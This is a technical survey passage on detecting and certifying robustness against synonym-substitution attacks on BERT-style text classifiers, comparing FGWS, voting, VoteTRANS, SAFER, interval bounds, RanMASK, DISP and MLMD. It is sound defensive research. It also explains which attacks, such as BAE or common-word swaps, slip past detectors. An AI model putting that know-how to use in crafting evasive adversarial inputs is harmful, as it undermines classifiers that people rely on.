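Mozes and colleagues based their detector on the fact that synonym attacks tend to replace common words, and most synonyms of a common word are less common. On IMDB, PWWS typically replaced words that occurred about 1,000 times in the training reviews with words that occurred about 80 times. All four attacks they studied typically substituted less common words, on both IMDB and SST-2.

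The difference is less clear on SST-2, whose training texts are much shorter. Many substitutes there never occur in the training data. Excluding those words reduces the effect size for PWWS (the difference between the two means in standard deviations) from 0.9 to 0.4 on SST-2, but only from 1.0 to 0.9 on IMDB.

The detector, frequency-guided word substitution (FGWS), is meant to reverse the swap. Here $c(w)$ is the number of times word $w$ occurs in the victim model's training data, and $z$ is the incoming text.

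1. Select every word in $z$ for which $c(w)$ is below a cut-off $\delta$.
2. For each selected word, form the synonym set $S(w)$ from its WordNet synonyms and its nearest GloVe neighbours (six for IMDB and eight for SST-2).
3. Find the commonest member of the set, $w^* = \arg\max_{v \in S(w)} c(v)$, and put it in place of $w$ if it is more frequent than $w$. Call the rewritten text $z^*$.
4. Let $y$ be the category that the victim model assigns to $z$, and $p_y$ its probability for that category. Flag the text if

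$$p_y(z) - p_y(z^*) > \gamma$$

The threshold $\gamma$ controls the false positive rate, which Mozes and colleagues set at roughly 10%.

In the romantic comedy example, the detector replaces "impertinent" with "smart" and "odoriferous" with "sweet", which restores the original phrase. The victim model's probability for "negative" drops from 56.3% to 0.1%, so the detector flags the text.

FGWS detected attacks on RoBERTa classifiers with an F1 of up to 91.4% on IMDB. The highest score was for a simple baseline attack from Ren and colleagues, which Mozes and colleagues also used to choose $\delta$. On the two stronger attacks, FGWS had an F1 of 85.4% for the genetic attack and 82.3% for PWWS, compared with 78.3% and 75.4% for DISP, the older BERT-based system. On SST-2, FGWS scored 67.7% and 74.2% on the same two attacks. The texts in SST-2 are shorter, so the detector has fewer words to use,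 and the frequency difference is also smaller.

FGWS often damages clean text. In one film review, it changed "I wholeheartedly recommend this DVD" to "I disagree recommend this DVD". Together with several other swaps, this moved the classifier's prediction from 99.4% positive to 50.1% negative and caused a false alarm. FGWS also changed the skateboarder Tony Hawk's name to "kevin pitch". Step 2 uses ordinary GloVe vectors, without counter-fitting, so a word's neighbours can include its opposites and words that merely appear beside it.

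The detector also misses swaps that use fairly common words. The genetic attack changed "the same old killings" to "the same ancient killings", which flipped the answer. "Ancient" occurs about 160 times in the training reviews, too often to fall below the cut-off, so the detector left the review unchanged.

### Voting over random rewordings

A detector can also do without finding the altered words. Wang, Xiong and He (2021), in *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote*, reasoned that the swaps in an adversarial example work together, and that random changes to the text would break the combination. Their detector works as follows:

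1. Build a synonym set for each word from WordNet and up to six neighbours in the counter-fitted vectors.
2. Set aside the most frequent 2% of the vocabulary, which includes words like "the".
3. From the remaining words, pick a random selection equal to 60% of the text's length, or 80% for long texts like film reviews, and replace each with a random member of its set.
4. Make 25 such copies, run the victim model on each, and add up its raw scores for every category.
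5. Flag the text if the category with the highest total differs from the victim model's answer to the text as it arrived.

The vote also gives a corrected answer. Using that answer for every text raised or lowered accuracy on clean data by at most 1.3 points. Using 25 copies reduces the effect of any single bad rewording, and results were already stable with 10.

Wang, Xiong and He compared the method with DISP and FGWS on five synonym attacks. The table shows the average F1 with BERT as the victim model.

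| Detector | AG News | IMDB | Yahoo! Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DISP | 78.9% | 79.6% | 76.0% |
| FGWS | 87.1% | 91.8% | 88.8% |
| Randomized Substitution and Vote | 92.1% | 96.5% | 93.0% |

The two dictionary methods ranked in the same order for RoBERTa and for a smaller word-based network, but the scores aren't comparable with those from other papers. For PWWS attacks on RoBERTa with IMDB reviews, Wang, Xiong and He report an F1 of 89.1% for FGWS, while its inventors reported 82.3%.

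In one of their examples, TextFooler had altered a news item about a security flaw in web browsers, and the victim model changed its label from science and technology to world news with 54.2% confidence. The rewordings in the random copies were rough, such as "a security flaw that blue users at risk", where "blue" replaces "puts", but the vote still restored the science and technology label with 93.6% confidence.

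### Checking one word at a time

Random substitution changes most of a text at once, whereas changing one word at a time can also reveal which word the attacker altered. *CHECKHARD* (Nguyen-Son, Ung and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "a warm, funny, engaging film", which the PWWS attack turned into "a warm, laughable, charter film". Replacing "film" with "movie", "show" or "footage" doesn't change the classifier's wrong answer, but replacing "charter" with "engage" or "engaging" does. For each word, the detector measures the share of replacements that change the label. It flags the text if any word's share exceeds a threshold, which is set using attacked texts.

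A year later, Nguyen-Son, Hidano and colleagues (2023), in *VoteTRANS*, removed the threshold by using a majority vote. VoteTRANS borrows its parts from an existing attack program:

1. Rank the words of the text by importance, as the attack would.
2. Take the most important word, generate the attack's replacements for it, and discard those that fail the attack's own similarity checks.
3. Run the victim model on each version of the text that remains and find the majority label.
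4. If the original label loses or ties, flag the text and stop. Otherwise, move on to the next word.
5. If no word causes a flag, treat the text as clean.

VoteTRANS needs only the victim model's final answers, because the confidence scores used in the ranking affect only its speed. In one example, PWWS changed a news item about "a project to test wireless public transport" to "a project to tryout radiocommunication public transport", and the label changed from science and technology to business. When VoteTRANS replaces "radiocommunication" with "radio" and "wireless", the label changes back.

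VoteTRANS usually also counts votes from a second classifier trained for the same task, which Nguyen-Son and colleagues call a support model. The two models contribute equal numbers of votes, and a tie counts as an attack. If the victim model predicts "business" for every version of a text and the support model always predicts "science and technology", VoteTRANS flags the text because the two classifiers disagree, even though no replacement changed the victim model's prediction.

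VoteTRANS, usually with RoBERTa as its support model, averaged an F1 of 93.0% over 14 combinations of attack, victim model and dataset, compared with 77.5% for FGWS. The test sets paired each attacked text with its original, which the victim model had classified correctly. Real traffic also contains clean texts that the victim model misclassifies. A support model that classifies these texts correctly would trigger false alarms on many of them, and this test doesn't count those false alarms.

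### How many of the synonyms are synonyms

"Charter" got into the film review because "engage" can mean "hire", as in engaging a boat. Chiang and Lee (2022) examined how often this happens in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* In "I highly recommend it", "recommend" means "express a good opinion of", and WordNet's only other word for that sense is "commend". WordNet groups another sense of "recommend" with "urge" and "advocate". PWWS puts all three words in one list without checking which sense the text uses.

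Chiang and Lee examined 26,600 word swaps that PWWS had made in AG News texts, using a program to identify the sense of each original word. Only about 20% of the substitutes were synonyms for that sense. Another 75% were synonyms for a different sense, and most of the rest were other forms of the same word.

Word vectors did worse. Of a word's 30 nearest counter-fitted neighbours, an average of 0.22 were synonyms in the right sense, 1.01 were synonyms in another sense, and 1.55 were different forms of the word. The remaining 27 or so had none of these relations to it. The neighbours of "team" included "appliance", "computers" and "chore". When BERT predicted 30 words to fill the word's place, an average of only 0.08 were synonyms in the right sense. Its predictions also included a few antonyms, while the counter-fitted lists had none.

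These counts somewhat understate how good the neighbours are. Chiang and Lee treated WordNet as the standard, so they counted near-synonyms as unrelated when WordNet puts them in separate sets, and no human judged those words. They also looked at 30 neighbours, while the Synonym Encoding Method uses at most 10 and Randomized Substitution and Vote at most six. The closest neighbours are probably better synonyms than the 20th or 30th.

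Shorter lists don't solve the problem of word senses, however. Chiang and Lee tested whether distance in the counter-fitted vectors could separate right-sense synonyms from wrong-sense ones. It scored 0.627 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.98 at separating synonyms from antonyms, which the vectors were adjusted to do. The Synonym Encoding Method can't distinguish a word's senses because it gives the word the same code in every context.

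### Why poor synonyms can still expose an attack

Bad synonyms are a serious flaw in an attack, since the altered text is supposed to keep its meaning. They matter less in a detector, because nobody has to read its reworded copies and the rewording only needs to affect attacked texts more than clean ones.

Attacked texts are fragile because they usually sit just past the boundary between two categories. Almost any change can move them back, while a clean text can change a lot and stay in its category. Wang, Xiong and He tested this on AG News by replacing random words with a meaningless "unknown" token. With 40% of the words replaced, a word-based network still classified more than 90% of clean texts correctly, and half of the TextFooler attacks no longer worked. Using random synonyms instead restored more of the attacked texts and did less harm to the clean ones, so preserving meaning helps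 but isn't necessary.

VoteTRANS provides better evidence because it can take its replacements from any attack program. The next table shows how well it detected PWWS attacks on AG News with different kinds of replacement.

| Replacements in VoteTRANS | F1 without support model | F1 with RoBERTa as support |
|---|---|---|
| WordNet synonyms, as in the attack | 95.2% | 96.5% |
| BERT's predictions (BAE) | 94.4% | 96.7% |
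| Spelling changes (DeepWordBug) | 94.2% | 95.2% |
| Deleted words (Input-Reduction) | 93.8% | 92.8% |
| Counter-fitted neighbours (TextFooler) | 91.1% | 96.5% |
| Another lexical database, HowNet (PSO) | 88.1% | 96.1% |
| Swapped names, places and numbers (Checklist) | 41.4% | 83.9% |

In this test, misspelling or deleting words exposed the synonym swaps better than two other sources of synonyms did, and came within about one percentage point of WordNet. Swapping names, places and numbers failed because it seldom changes the words that the attacker changed. Adding a support model raised even that method's score to 83.9%, which suggests that this second classifier can do much of the detection.

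FGWS also performs worse when it misses the altered words. Mozes and colleagues tested a naive version that replaces only words absent from the training data, each with a random related word. For PWWS attacks on a word-based network with IMDB reviews, the naive version had an F1 of 45.4%, compared with 83.9% for the full method. Many of PWWS's substitutes occur in the training data, so the naive version left them in place.

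The argument from fragility is limited because an attack can continue past the decision boundary. VoteTRANS scored an F1 of 79.2% on AG News attacks that the victim model misclassified with at least 90% confidence.

### When the attacker uses other words

The four methods depend to different degrees on having the same synonyms as the attacker, and the Synonym Encoding Method depends on them most. A swap has no effect on the classifier if the attacker's word is in the same cluster as the original, but otherwise the method doesn't block it.

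FGWS needs a synonym set that leads back to the original word, or at least to a harmless common one. *CHECKHARD* reports that FGWS works best against PWWS, which takes words from WordNet without checking the context. BAE, which uses BERT's predictions, is much harder for FGWS to detect. Those predictions are seldom rare words, so FGWS often doesn't look them up. When it does, it seldom recovers the original word, because the predictions are rarely WordNet synonyms of it.

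VoteTRANS loses less. Nguyen-Son and colleagues tested it on BAE attacks against DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, first with BAE's own replacements and then with WordNet synonyms. They used RoBERTa as the support model in both tests.

| Texts | Average length | FGWS | VoteTRANS, BAE's replacements | VoteTRANS, WordNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 236 words | 65.6% | 97.7% | 96.3% |
| AG News | 39 words | 55.8% | 85.8% | 85.3% |
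| Rotten Tomatoes film reviews | 19 words | 29.4% | 79.1% | 65.5% |

Using the wrong word list lowered VoteTRANS's score by at most 1.4 points on long and medium texts, but by 13.6 points on very short ones, mostly because the share of attacks it caught fell from 80.8% to 60.8%. A long review gives the detector hundreds of words to try, and it needs only one of them to change the vote. A 19-word sentence gives it few words to try, and WordNet has no entries for some of them.

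Randomized Substitution and Vote should also remain fairly effective, because it works by disturbing the text, not by finding the original words. The published tests don't settle this, because none of the five attacks takes its candidates from a language model, and at least three use WordNet or counter-fitted vectors, the same two sources as the detector.

Names, new slang and specialist terms often have no synonym set, and a dictionary method can't replace a word its dictionary doesn't list. Some attacks, such as BAE, can also insert an extra word instead of substituting one, so there is no original word to restore. VoteTRANS can handle insertions if the attack program it borrows deletes words, but then it no longer needs synonyms.

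## What enumerating synonyms costs

Most of the detectors in the previous section need a list of synonyms, and Goyal and colleagues see this as a reason to look for other methods. Among the open problems near the end of their survey, they write that in practice it is "highly inefficient to compute and enumerate synonyms of words" to recognise altered text. They give no running time, operation count or citation for this claim, and they don't explain what they count as enumeration.

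Enumerating synonyms could mean building the synonym table, looking words up in it, assembling new texts from the synonyms, or running the victim model on those texts. Building a table for 50,000 words takes seconds or minutes, but testing every combination of synonyms in one short text can take over a million years.

### Building the table and looking words up

The slowest simple way to build a table is to compare every word with every other. A vocabulary of 50,000 words has about 1.25 billion pairs. If each word has a vector of 300 numbers, scaled to the same length, comparing two words takes 300 multiplications. The total is

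$$\frac{50{,}000^2}{2} \times 300 = 3.75 \times 10^{11}$$

The kind of graphics card Zhu and colleagues used for their tests can do more than ten trillion multiplications per second, so the arithmetic takes less than a second. Even an inefficient program should finish in minutes, and developers only have to run it once. Adding a new word later takes 15 million multiplications. Developers who use WordNet can skip this step because people have already compiled its synonym sets.

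Lookups take even less computation. A table with ten neighbours for each word has half a million entries and fits in a few megabytes. The program can go straight to the entry it needs, so a 161-word film review takes at most 161 lookups, a tiny fraction of the computation needed to run BERT once.

Enumerating synonyms takes more computation if they depend on the context. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia et al., 2019) describes an attack that accepts a swap only if a language model assigns the new text nearly as high a probability as the old one. Each swap changes the context for the next, so the attack has to keep running the language model. Jia and colleagues reduced this work by judging every swap against the original text. A detector could use a similar check to remove synonyms for the wrong sense of a word, but it would then have to run a language model on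 every incoming text.

### Testing every combination

Suppose a text has ten replaceable words with six alternatives each. Counting the word already there, each position has seven options, which gives

$$7^{10} = 282{,}475{,}249$$

possible texts. Zhu and colleagues' victim model, a version of BERT, classified 2,444 AG News texts in 8.9 seconds, or about 275 per second. At that speed it would need 12 days to test every version of a single incoming text. With 19 replaceable words, it would need about 1.3 million years.

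Jia and colleagues allowed up to eight replacements per word and kept only those that passed the language-model check. The IMDB reviews still had a median of $10^{31}$ possible versions and a maximum of $10^{271}$. With seven options per word, a review needs only about 37 replaceable words to reach $10^{31}$ versions.

Limiting the number of changes helps. If $m$ words have $s$ alternatives each and at most $\delta$ of them can change, the number of texts is

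$$\sum_{j=0}^{\delta} \binom{m}{j} s^j$$

If ten words in a text have six alternatives each and at most three words can be changed, there are 1 + 60 + 1,620 + 25,920 = 27,601 possible texts, including the original. BERT could process them all in under two minutes.

Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) ran exhaustive checks like this on short film review excerpts in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*. The table shows the largest number of versions they found for any one excerpt.

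| Kind of change | Up to one | Up to two | Up to three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym swaps | 49 | 674 | 5,136 |
| Letters replaced by neighbours on the keyboard | 206 | 21,116 | 1,436,026 |

Researchers could check every version of a text with up to five synonym swaps or three typos before the number of versions became unmanageable. These checks exposed weaknesses that an ordinary attack had missed. One model had trained on typos made by HotFlip, an attack that uses the model's gradients to choose each change. It classified 74.9% of texts correctly under that attack, but only 25.8% of texts kept the right label in every version with up to three typos. HotFlip also failed to find that changing "provides" to "gives" in a positive review made a classifier call it negative.

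Exhaustive checking shows whether any allowed change could fool the classifier. A detector only has to decide whether someone has already altered the text it received, which it can do with a small sample of the possible texts. None of the dictionary methods in the previous section tests every combination.

### The cost of each extra query

The next table shows how many times each method runs a classifier on a text with ten replaceable words and six alternatives for each. The running times assume the classifier processes 275 short news texts per second, and they include only the classifier.

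| Method | Runs per text | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Replace each word with a precomputed code | 1 | 0.004 seconds |
| Replace rare words with their commonest synonym | 2 | 0.007 seconds |
| Vote over 25 random rewordings | 26 | 0.09 seconds |
| Try every synonym, one word at a time | 61 | 0.22 seconds |
| Sample 5,000 rewordings to prove that no swap works | 5,000 | 18 seconds |
| Try every combination of up to three swaps | 27,601 | 100 seconds |
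| Try every combination | 282,475,249 | 12 days |

Trying synonyms one word at a time takes 60 queries, plus one for the text as received. The number grows in proportion to the length of the text and the number of synonyms per word, not exponentially. If all 161 words of a typical film review had six alternatives, the method would need 967 queries, including the one for the text as received.

The extra computation matters most for a busy service. A graphics card that handles 275 texts per second without a detector would handle about 11 with the 25-copy vote and fewer than five with the word-by-word method. A company that pays for each call to a rented classifier would pay 26 times as much with the vote and 61 times as much with the word-by-word method.

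VoteTRANS can also need the most queries for clean texts, which make up most real traffic. It stops as soon as one word exposes an attack, so an altered text may take only a few queries, but it has to work through every word of a clean text.

Replacing each word with a precomputed code avoids the extra queries but can discard information. Jia and colleagues considered giving the same code to all words connected by a chain of neighbours. This would have put 19,122 of their 50,000 words in one group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". The Synonym Encoding Method doesn't merge whole chains.

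### Attackers have the same problem

An attacker can't try every combination either. In BERT-ATTACK, even a single word can have millions of candidate replacements if BERT splits it into pieces. With 48 suggestions for each piece, a four-piece word has $48^4$, or 5,308,416, candidates. Testing them all would take more than five hours at the speed above.

Attacks avoid trying every combination of synonyms by changing one word at a time. In *Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks* (Yang, Liu and He, 2024), TextFooler used an average of 1,533 queries per IMDB review against an ordinary BERT classifier, and BERT-ATTACK used 2,237. Although these queries covered only a tiny fraction of the possible texts, TextFooler cut the classifier's accuracy from 95.0% to 24.5%, and BERT-ATTACK cut it to 20.3%.

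A detector needs far fewer queries per text than these attacks, but the defender has to run it on every text. If 100 texts out of 100,000 are adversarial and each took 1,533 queries to make, the attackers used about 153,000 queries. A 25-copy vote on all 100,000 texts adds 2.5 million, roughly 16 times as many. If the texts are short, one graphics card can run these in about two and a half hours. Many companies could afford this, but it may be too slow or expensive for a service that classifies millions of messages an hour.

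### Sampling the combinations

Some methods can prove that no combination of synonyms changes the classifier's answer, without listing the combinations. Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, do this with random samples:

1. Give each word a list of up to 100 words that it connects to through chains of synonyms, starting with the closest.
2. Make a copy of the text in which a random member of each word's list takes its place.
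3. Run the classifier on many such copies and choose the most common answer.

Two synonyms with the same list produce the same random copies, so swapping one for the other makes no difference. If their lists differ slightly, the swap can change the vote only slightly. Let $q_i$ be the smallest share of word $i$'s list that also appears in the list of one of its synonyms. An attacker who swaps any or all of the words can change the share of votes for a category by at most

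$$q_X = 1 - \prod_i q_i$$

The attack can take at most $q_X$ from the leading category and give the same amount to the runner-up, so no combination of swaps can change the answer if the lead is larger than $2q_X$.

The lists need to overlap almost completely. If ten words have 99% overlap and the rest have 100%, the leading category needs a margin of just over 19 percentage points. If those ten words have only 95% overlap, it needs more than 80 points. Complete overlap is possible because every word in a chain of fewer than 100 words gets the same list.

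Ye and colleagues used 5,000 random copies per text. With two categories, allowing for sampling error adds 4.6 points to the required lead. The 25-copy vote from the previous section uses the same kind of sampling but needs far fewer copies, because it only estimates the most likely answer and doesn't prove anything about other texts.

On IMDB, Ye and colleagues proved that a BERT classifier would label 87.35% of reviews correctly whatever synonyms from the table an attacker chose. An ordinary BERT classifier got 91% right on clean reviews and 20.1% under TextFooler. In tests with a smaller network, proven accuracy on IMDB varied with the length of the synonym lists, from 65.6% with 20 words to 81.2% with 100 and 65.1% with 1,000. Very long lists make the copies so different from the original that the classifier starts to fail on clean text too.

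The proof covers only swaps in the defender's table. An attacker who uses other words, or who misspells them, is outside it.

### Interval bounds

Jia et al. and Huang et al. cover all the combinations with a different technique, interval bound propagation. A neural network first converts each word into a vector. For each position in the text, the method records the lowest and highest value of every coordinate across the vectors of the word and its allowed replacements. These ranges form a box that contains every possible choice. The method then calculates the range of values each layer of the network could produce from the ranges of the layer before. If the lowest possible score for the correct category is above the highest possible score for every other category, no combination of swaps can change the answer.

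After the first layer, calculating the lower and upper limits takes about as much work as running the network twice, however many combinations of synonyms there are. Jia and colleagues checked 1,000 IMDB reviews in five seconds. A genetic attack on the same reviews took over three hours, and even if it had failed on every review, that wouldn't have proved the classifier was safe.

The method loses precision because the box also contains points that don't correspond to any word. Suppose one word has the coordinates (1, 0), its only synonym has (2, 3), and the network calculates twice the first coordinate minus the second. The real results are 2 and 1. But the method tracks only the range of each coordinate, 1 to 2 for the first and 0 to 3 for the second, so it produces a range of −1 to 4. Later layers start from this range and can widen it further. The limits remain valid, but they may become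 too wide to prove anything.

This happened with normally trained networks. The method could prove one of them safe on only 0.1% of IMDB reviews. Jia and colleagues then trained the network to keep the ranges narrow, which raised the figure to 74.2%. The network still classified 75.0% of reviews correctly under the genetic attack, so the limits were now quite tight. But accuracy on clean reviews fell from 89% to 81%, and each pass through the training data took two to four times as long.

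Both teams used small networks. Huang and colleagues expect the limits to become looser as networks get deeper, and Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, say this looseness makes the method hard to apply to BERT. Ye and colleagues add that the method works with vectors for whole words, whereas models such as BERT take word fragments as input.

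Goyal and colleagues also list scale as an open problem, writing that methods for proving robustness don't work on large, practical networks. That is a fair criticism of interval bounds, but random sampling needs only the classifier's answers and has worked on BERT. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) uses random sampling for this reason. The main drawback of random sampling is that it requires many runs per text.

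### Dropping the synonym set

Zeng and colleagues' method, RanMASK, replaces random words with blanks instead of synonyms. It classifies many masked copies of a text and takes a vote. If the copies hide most of the text, few of them will contain all the words the attacker changed. The defender doesn't need to know where the attacker found the replacements, and the method also covers misspellings.

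A long text has too many possible masks to try them all. Zeng and colleagues say that there are 1,860,480 ways to mask five words out of 20, but this counts each set of five words once for every order in which they could be chosen. There are 15,504 different masked texts. Even so, the count grows quickly with length, so the method uses 1,000 random copies to classify a text and 5,000 to prove that the answer is safe.

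The proof depends on how often a changed word stays visible. If a text has $h$ words, $k$ of them remain visible, and the attacker changed $d$, the chance that a copy shows at least one changed word is

$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{h-d}{k} \Big/ \binom{h}{k}$$

If 90% of the words in a 40-word news item are masked, four remain visible. If an attacker changed five of the 40 words, 43% of the masked copies will show at least one changed word. By Zeng and colleagues' formula, about 87% of the masked copies of the original text must then be classified correctly to prove that the changes can't alter the answer. With six changed words, the requirement is about 99%, and with seven, no proof is possible. This fits their results on AG News, where they could guarantee the right answer for more than half the texts against changes to any five words. On SST-2, where the texts are shorter and often depend on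 one or two emotional words, the best result was two changed words.

The formula in the proof includes the chance that a copy still gets the right label when it shows a changed word. Zeng and colleagues estimate this chance by averaging over random positions, which weakens the proof because a real attacker would choose the most damaging ones. Assuming the worst positions would raise the required share for five changed words from 87% to about 93%.

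*RobustMask* (2025) applies random masking to models that rank documents, also to avoid listing every possible altered document.

A classifier can also be trained without a synonym list. Yang, Liu and He (2025) argue in *Synonym-unaware Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks* that defenders often can't know which synonyms an attacker will use. During training, their method shifts each text's word vectors slightly in the direction that most increases the classifier's error, then teaches the classifier to give the right answer anyway. The shifted vectors don't have to match any real word.

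In the 2024 version of the work, this raised BERT's accuracy on IMDB from 24.5% to 70.8% under TextFooler and from 20.3% to 55.1% under BERT-ATTACK. Accuracy on clean reviews stayed at 95.0%. The method adds no queries when the classifier is in use, because all the extra work happens during training. Each training step takes about twice the usual computation, and the developers must be able to retrain the classifier. Like the proofs above, the method doesn't flag altered texts.

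### Keeping the table up to date

A synonym table also takes human work, which none of these calculations includes. As language changes, someone has to notice new words and meanings and decide what counts as a synonym.

Gaps in synonym tables are common even for ordinary English. In Jia and colleagues' vocabulary of 50,000 words, 24,389 had no neighbours close enough to count as replacements. Some of these, such as names, probably have no true synonym, so not every gap is a defect. Specialist fields are harder to cover because near-synonyms in everyday English can have different meanings in a diagnosis or contract. A hospital or law firm might need experts to decide which terms are interchangeable.

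In a language without a WordNet, developers can still calculate word vectors from a large collection of text. But to counter-fit them, someone would have to compile lists of synonyms and antonyms. Mrkšić and colleagues used more than 44,000 such pairs for English.

Developers can add a word to the tables used by frequency-guided substitution or the 25-copy vote without changing the victim model. But if they rebuild the clusters in the Synonym Encoding Method, they have to retrain the model, because it was trained on the old codes.

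A defender who expanded the table to match TextFooler's 50 candidates per word would need 500 queries instead of 60 to try them one at a time on ten words. The larger table would still miss some of the words a language model produces.

Computing and listing the synonyms of individual words takes little processing power, so Goyal and colleagues' claim is wrong if taken literally. It is correct for testing every combination of synonyms, but practical detectors don't do that. Their complaint is also reasonable for methods that make dozens or hundreds of queries per text, although removing the dictionary doesn't necessarily reduce the number of queries. A detector that deletes each word in turn uses no synonyms and still needs a query for every word. The better argument against synonym tables is that they are incomplete and need continual upkeep, which faster computers won't change.

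## Language models that find words out of place

WordNet lists "odoriferous" as a synonym of "sweet", but hardly anyone writes "odoriferous romantic comedy". A language model learns from large amounts of ordinary text which words tend to appear together, so it gives that phrase a very low probability. A defender can use such a model to find suspicious words without a synonym table, regardless of what source the attacker took them from.

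A language model can help detect an attack only if the attacker's words fit their context badly. They often do, because attacks such as PWWS choose synonyms without checking which sense of a word the text uses. But if an attack replaces "foolish" with "silly", the new word fits and the model has nothing unusual to detect.

### Perplexity

The perplexity of a text of $k$ tokens, $t_1$ to $t_k$, shows how improbable the text is under a language model:

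$$\mathrm{PPL} = P(t_1 t_2 \dots t_k)^{-1/k} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \log P(t_i \mid t_1 \dots t_{i-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 10 corresponds to an average choice among 10 equally likely tokens at each position.

Suppose a model gives the four words of "this sweet romantic comedy" probabilities of 0.1, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.8. Their product is 0.00008, so the perplexity is $0.00008^{-1/4}$, or about 10.6. Replacing "sweet" with "odoriferous", if it is 10,000 times less likely and the other probabilities stay the same, raises perplexity tenfold, to 106. In a 161-word film review, the same swap would raise it by only about 6%, because the formula averages over every word.

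Ge, Hu and Zhao (2023), in *Towards Trustworthy NLP*, used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of 20,981 adversarial texts and their originals. The adversarial texts had higher average perplexity in all 30 combinations of attack, classifier and dataset. For PWWS attacks on BERT, the average rose from 317 to 793 on SST-2 and from 93 to 185 on IMDB.

Clean and attacked texts overlap widely in perplexity despite these averages. The perplexity of the clean SST-2 excerpts in that comparison had a standard deviation of 618, almost twice the mean. The attacked IMDB reviews also had a lower average perplexity than the clean SST-2 excerpts, so a threshold that suits one collection can fail on another. Ge and colleagues compared each altered text with its original, which a detector never has.

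Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-2's perplexity as a detector on AG News. At a 10% false positive rate, it detected 69.5% of TextFooler attacks but only 31.4% of TF-adj attacks and 23.0% of BAE attacks, whose substitutes are probable words by design. On the longer IMDB reviews, perplexity detected only 43.9% of TextFooler attacks.

Lowering a text's perplexity isn't a reliable way to repair it either, since a more probable sentence can have a different meaning from the original. In *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) attacked the instructions that tell a language model how to classify texts. They then masked the words that affected perplexity most and chose replacements that made the instruction as probable as possible. This made the loss of accuracy about 16% larger on average.

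### Training a network to mark altered words

Perplexity gives one score for the whole text, but a network can also classify each word separately. *Learning to Discriminate Perturbations for Blocking Adversarial Attacks in Text Classification* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) does this with DISP, which uses two networks based on BERT and served as a comparison for several of the dictionary methods. The first network, called the discriminator, labels each token as altered or unaltered.

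The second network, the estimator, is meant to repair each token that the discriminator marks. Its input is the two tokens on each side of a blank, and its output is a list of 300 numbers, the predicted position of the missing word in an embedding space. DISP then inserts the word closest to that position. Zhou and colleagues didn't require the exact original word, because they assumed that one with a similar meaning would be enough for the classifier.

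The discriminator learned from new altered texts generated in each round of training with both character-level and word-level attacks. The table shows its F1 score for marking individual altered words.

| Alteration | SST-2 | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted letter | 92.8% | 65.2% |
| Deleted letter | 89.1% | 61.2% |
| Swapped letters | 91.0% | 63.9% |
| Random word | 73.3% | 44.5% |
| One of the 10 nearest words in an embedding space | 51.5% | 20.4% |

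The last row is the closest to a real synonym attack, and DISP did worst there. It was still much more selective than a spell checker. On IMDB, the spell checker found 94% of the words with an inserted letter, but only 4% of the words it flagged were altered. DISP found 51% of the words with an inserted letter, and 92% of its flags were correct.

When used to correct attacked SST-2 texts, DISP raised BERT's accuracy from 63.5% to 80.8%, compared with 92.3% on clean text. When Zhou and colleagues restored the original of every word the discriminator had marked, accuracy reached only 84.3%. Most of the remaining loss therefore came from the discriminator's mistakes rather than from poor replacements.

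Sometimes the surrounding words don't give enough context to recover the original word. In "My reaction in a word: disapponitment", DISP replaced the misspelled word with "that", and the classifier called the review positive. In "a painfulily funtny ode to gbad behavior", it changed "funtny" to "silly" and "gbad" to "one", and the classifier called a positive review negative.

DISP also needs adversarial examples for training, so it may miss attacks unlike those examples. A version trained on IMDB reached 80.0% accuracy on SST-2, compared with 80.8% for one trained on SST-2 itself. But both collections are film reviews and the attacks were of the same types, so this result is little evidence of how DISP would handle new attacks.

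### Masking and refilling every word

A masked language model such as RoBERTa is already trained to fill gaps in text, so a defender can use one without training it on attacks. *Masked Language Model Based Textual Adversarial Example Detection* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) introduces MLMD, a detector that masks one word at a time, takes RoBERTa's three best suggestions for the gap, and runs the victim model on the text with each suggestion in place.

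In a clean text, the label should nearly always stay the same. In an adversarial text, RoBERTa often replaces the attacker's word with a more ordinary one, and the label changes back. For a text $x$ with $n$ words and $k$ suggestions per word, the score is the share of refilled texts that keep the label:

$$S = \frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathbb{1}\left[f(u_{ij}) = f(x)\right]$$

Here $u_{ij}$ is the text with suggestion $j$ in position $i$, and $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the two labels match and 0 if they don't. A 20-word text produces 60 refilled versions, and if six of them get a different label, $S$ is 0.9. MLMD flags a text if $S$ falls below a threshold. Zhang and colleagues chose the threshold using a mix of clean and attacked texts, so the method still needs some adversarial examples.

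MLMD detected four attacks on a BERT classifier for AG News with F1 scores between 94.0% and 98.5%. Two of the attacks, DeepWordBug and TextBugger, change spelling. FGWS, the frequency-based dictionary method, scored 88.5% on PWWS and 86.8% on TextFooler. On the much shorter SST-2 texts, MLMD's F1 for TextFooler attacks ranged from 84.3% to 90.3%, depending on the victim model.

Zhang and colleagues explain the results with the idea of a manifold, the region where ordinary texts lie within the space of all possible texts. An attack pushes a text out of this region, and refilling a removed word pulls it back. But their tests suggest that refilling is only part of the explanation, since removing words one at a time was enough to expose most attacks. When they left the gaps blank, F1 fell from 98.5% to 96.2% for TextFooler and from 94.0% to 89.5% for DeepWordBug.

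MLMD needs many queries. For a 161-word film review, it runs RoBERTa 161 times and the victim model 484 times, three times for each word and once for the original text. In *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that at least 70% of the words in a text contributed little to detection. They counted a word as contributing little if no more than one of its three replacements changed the label.

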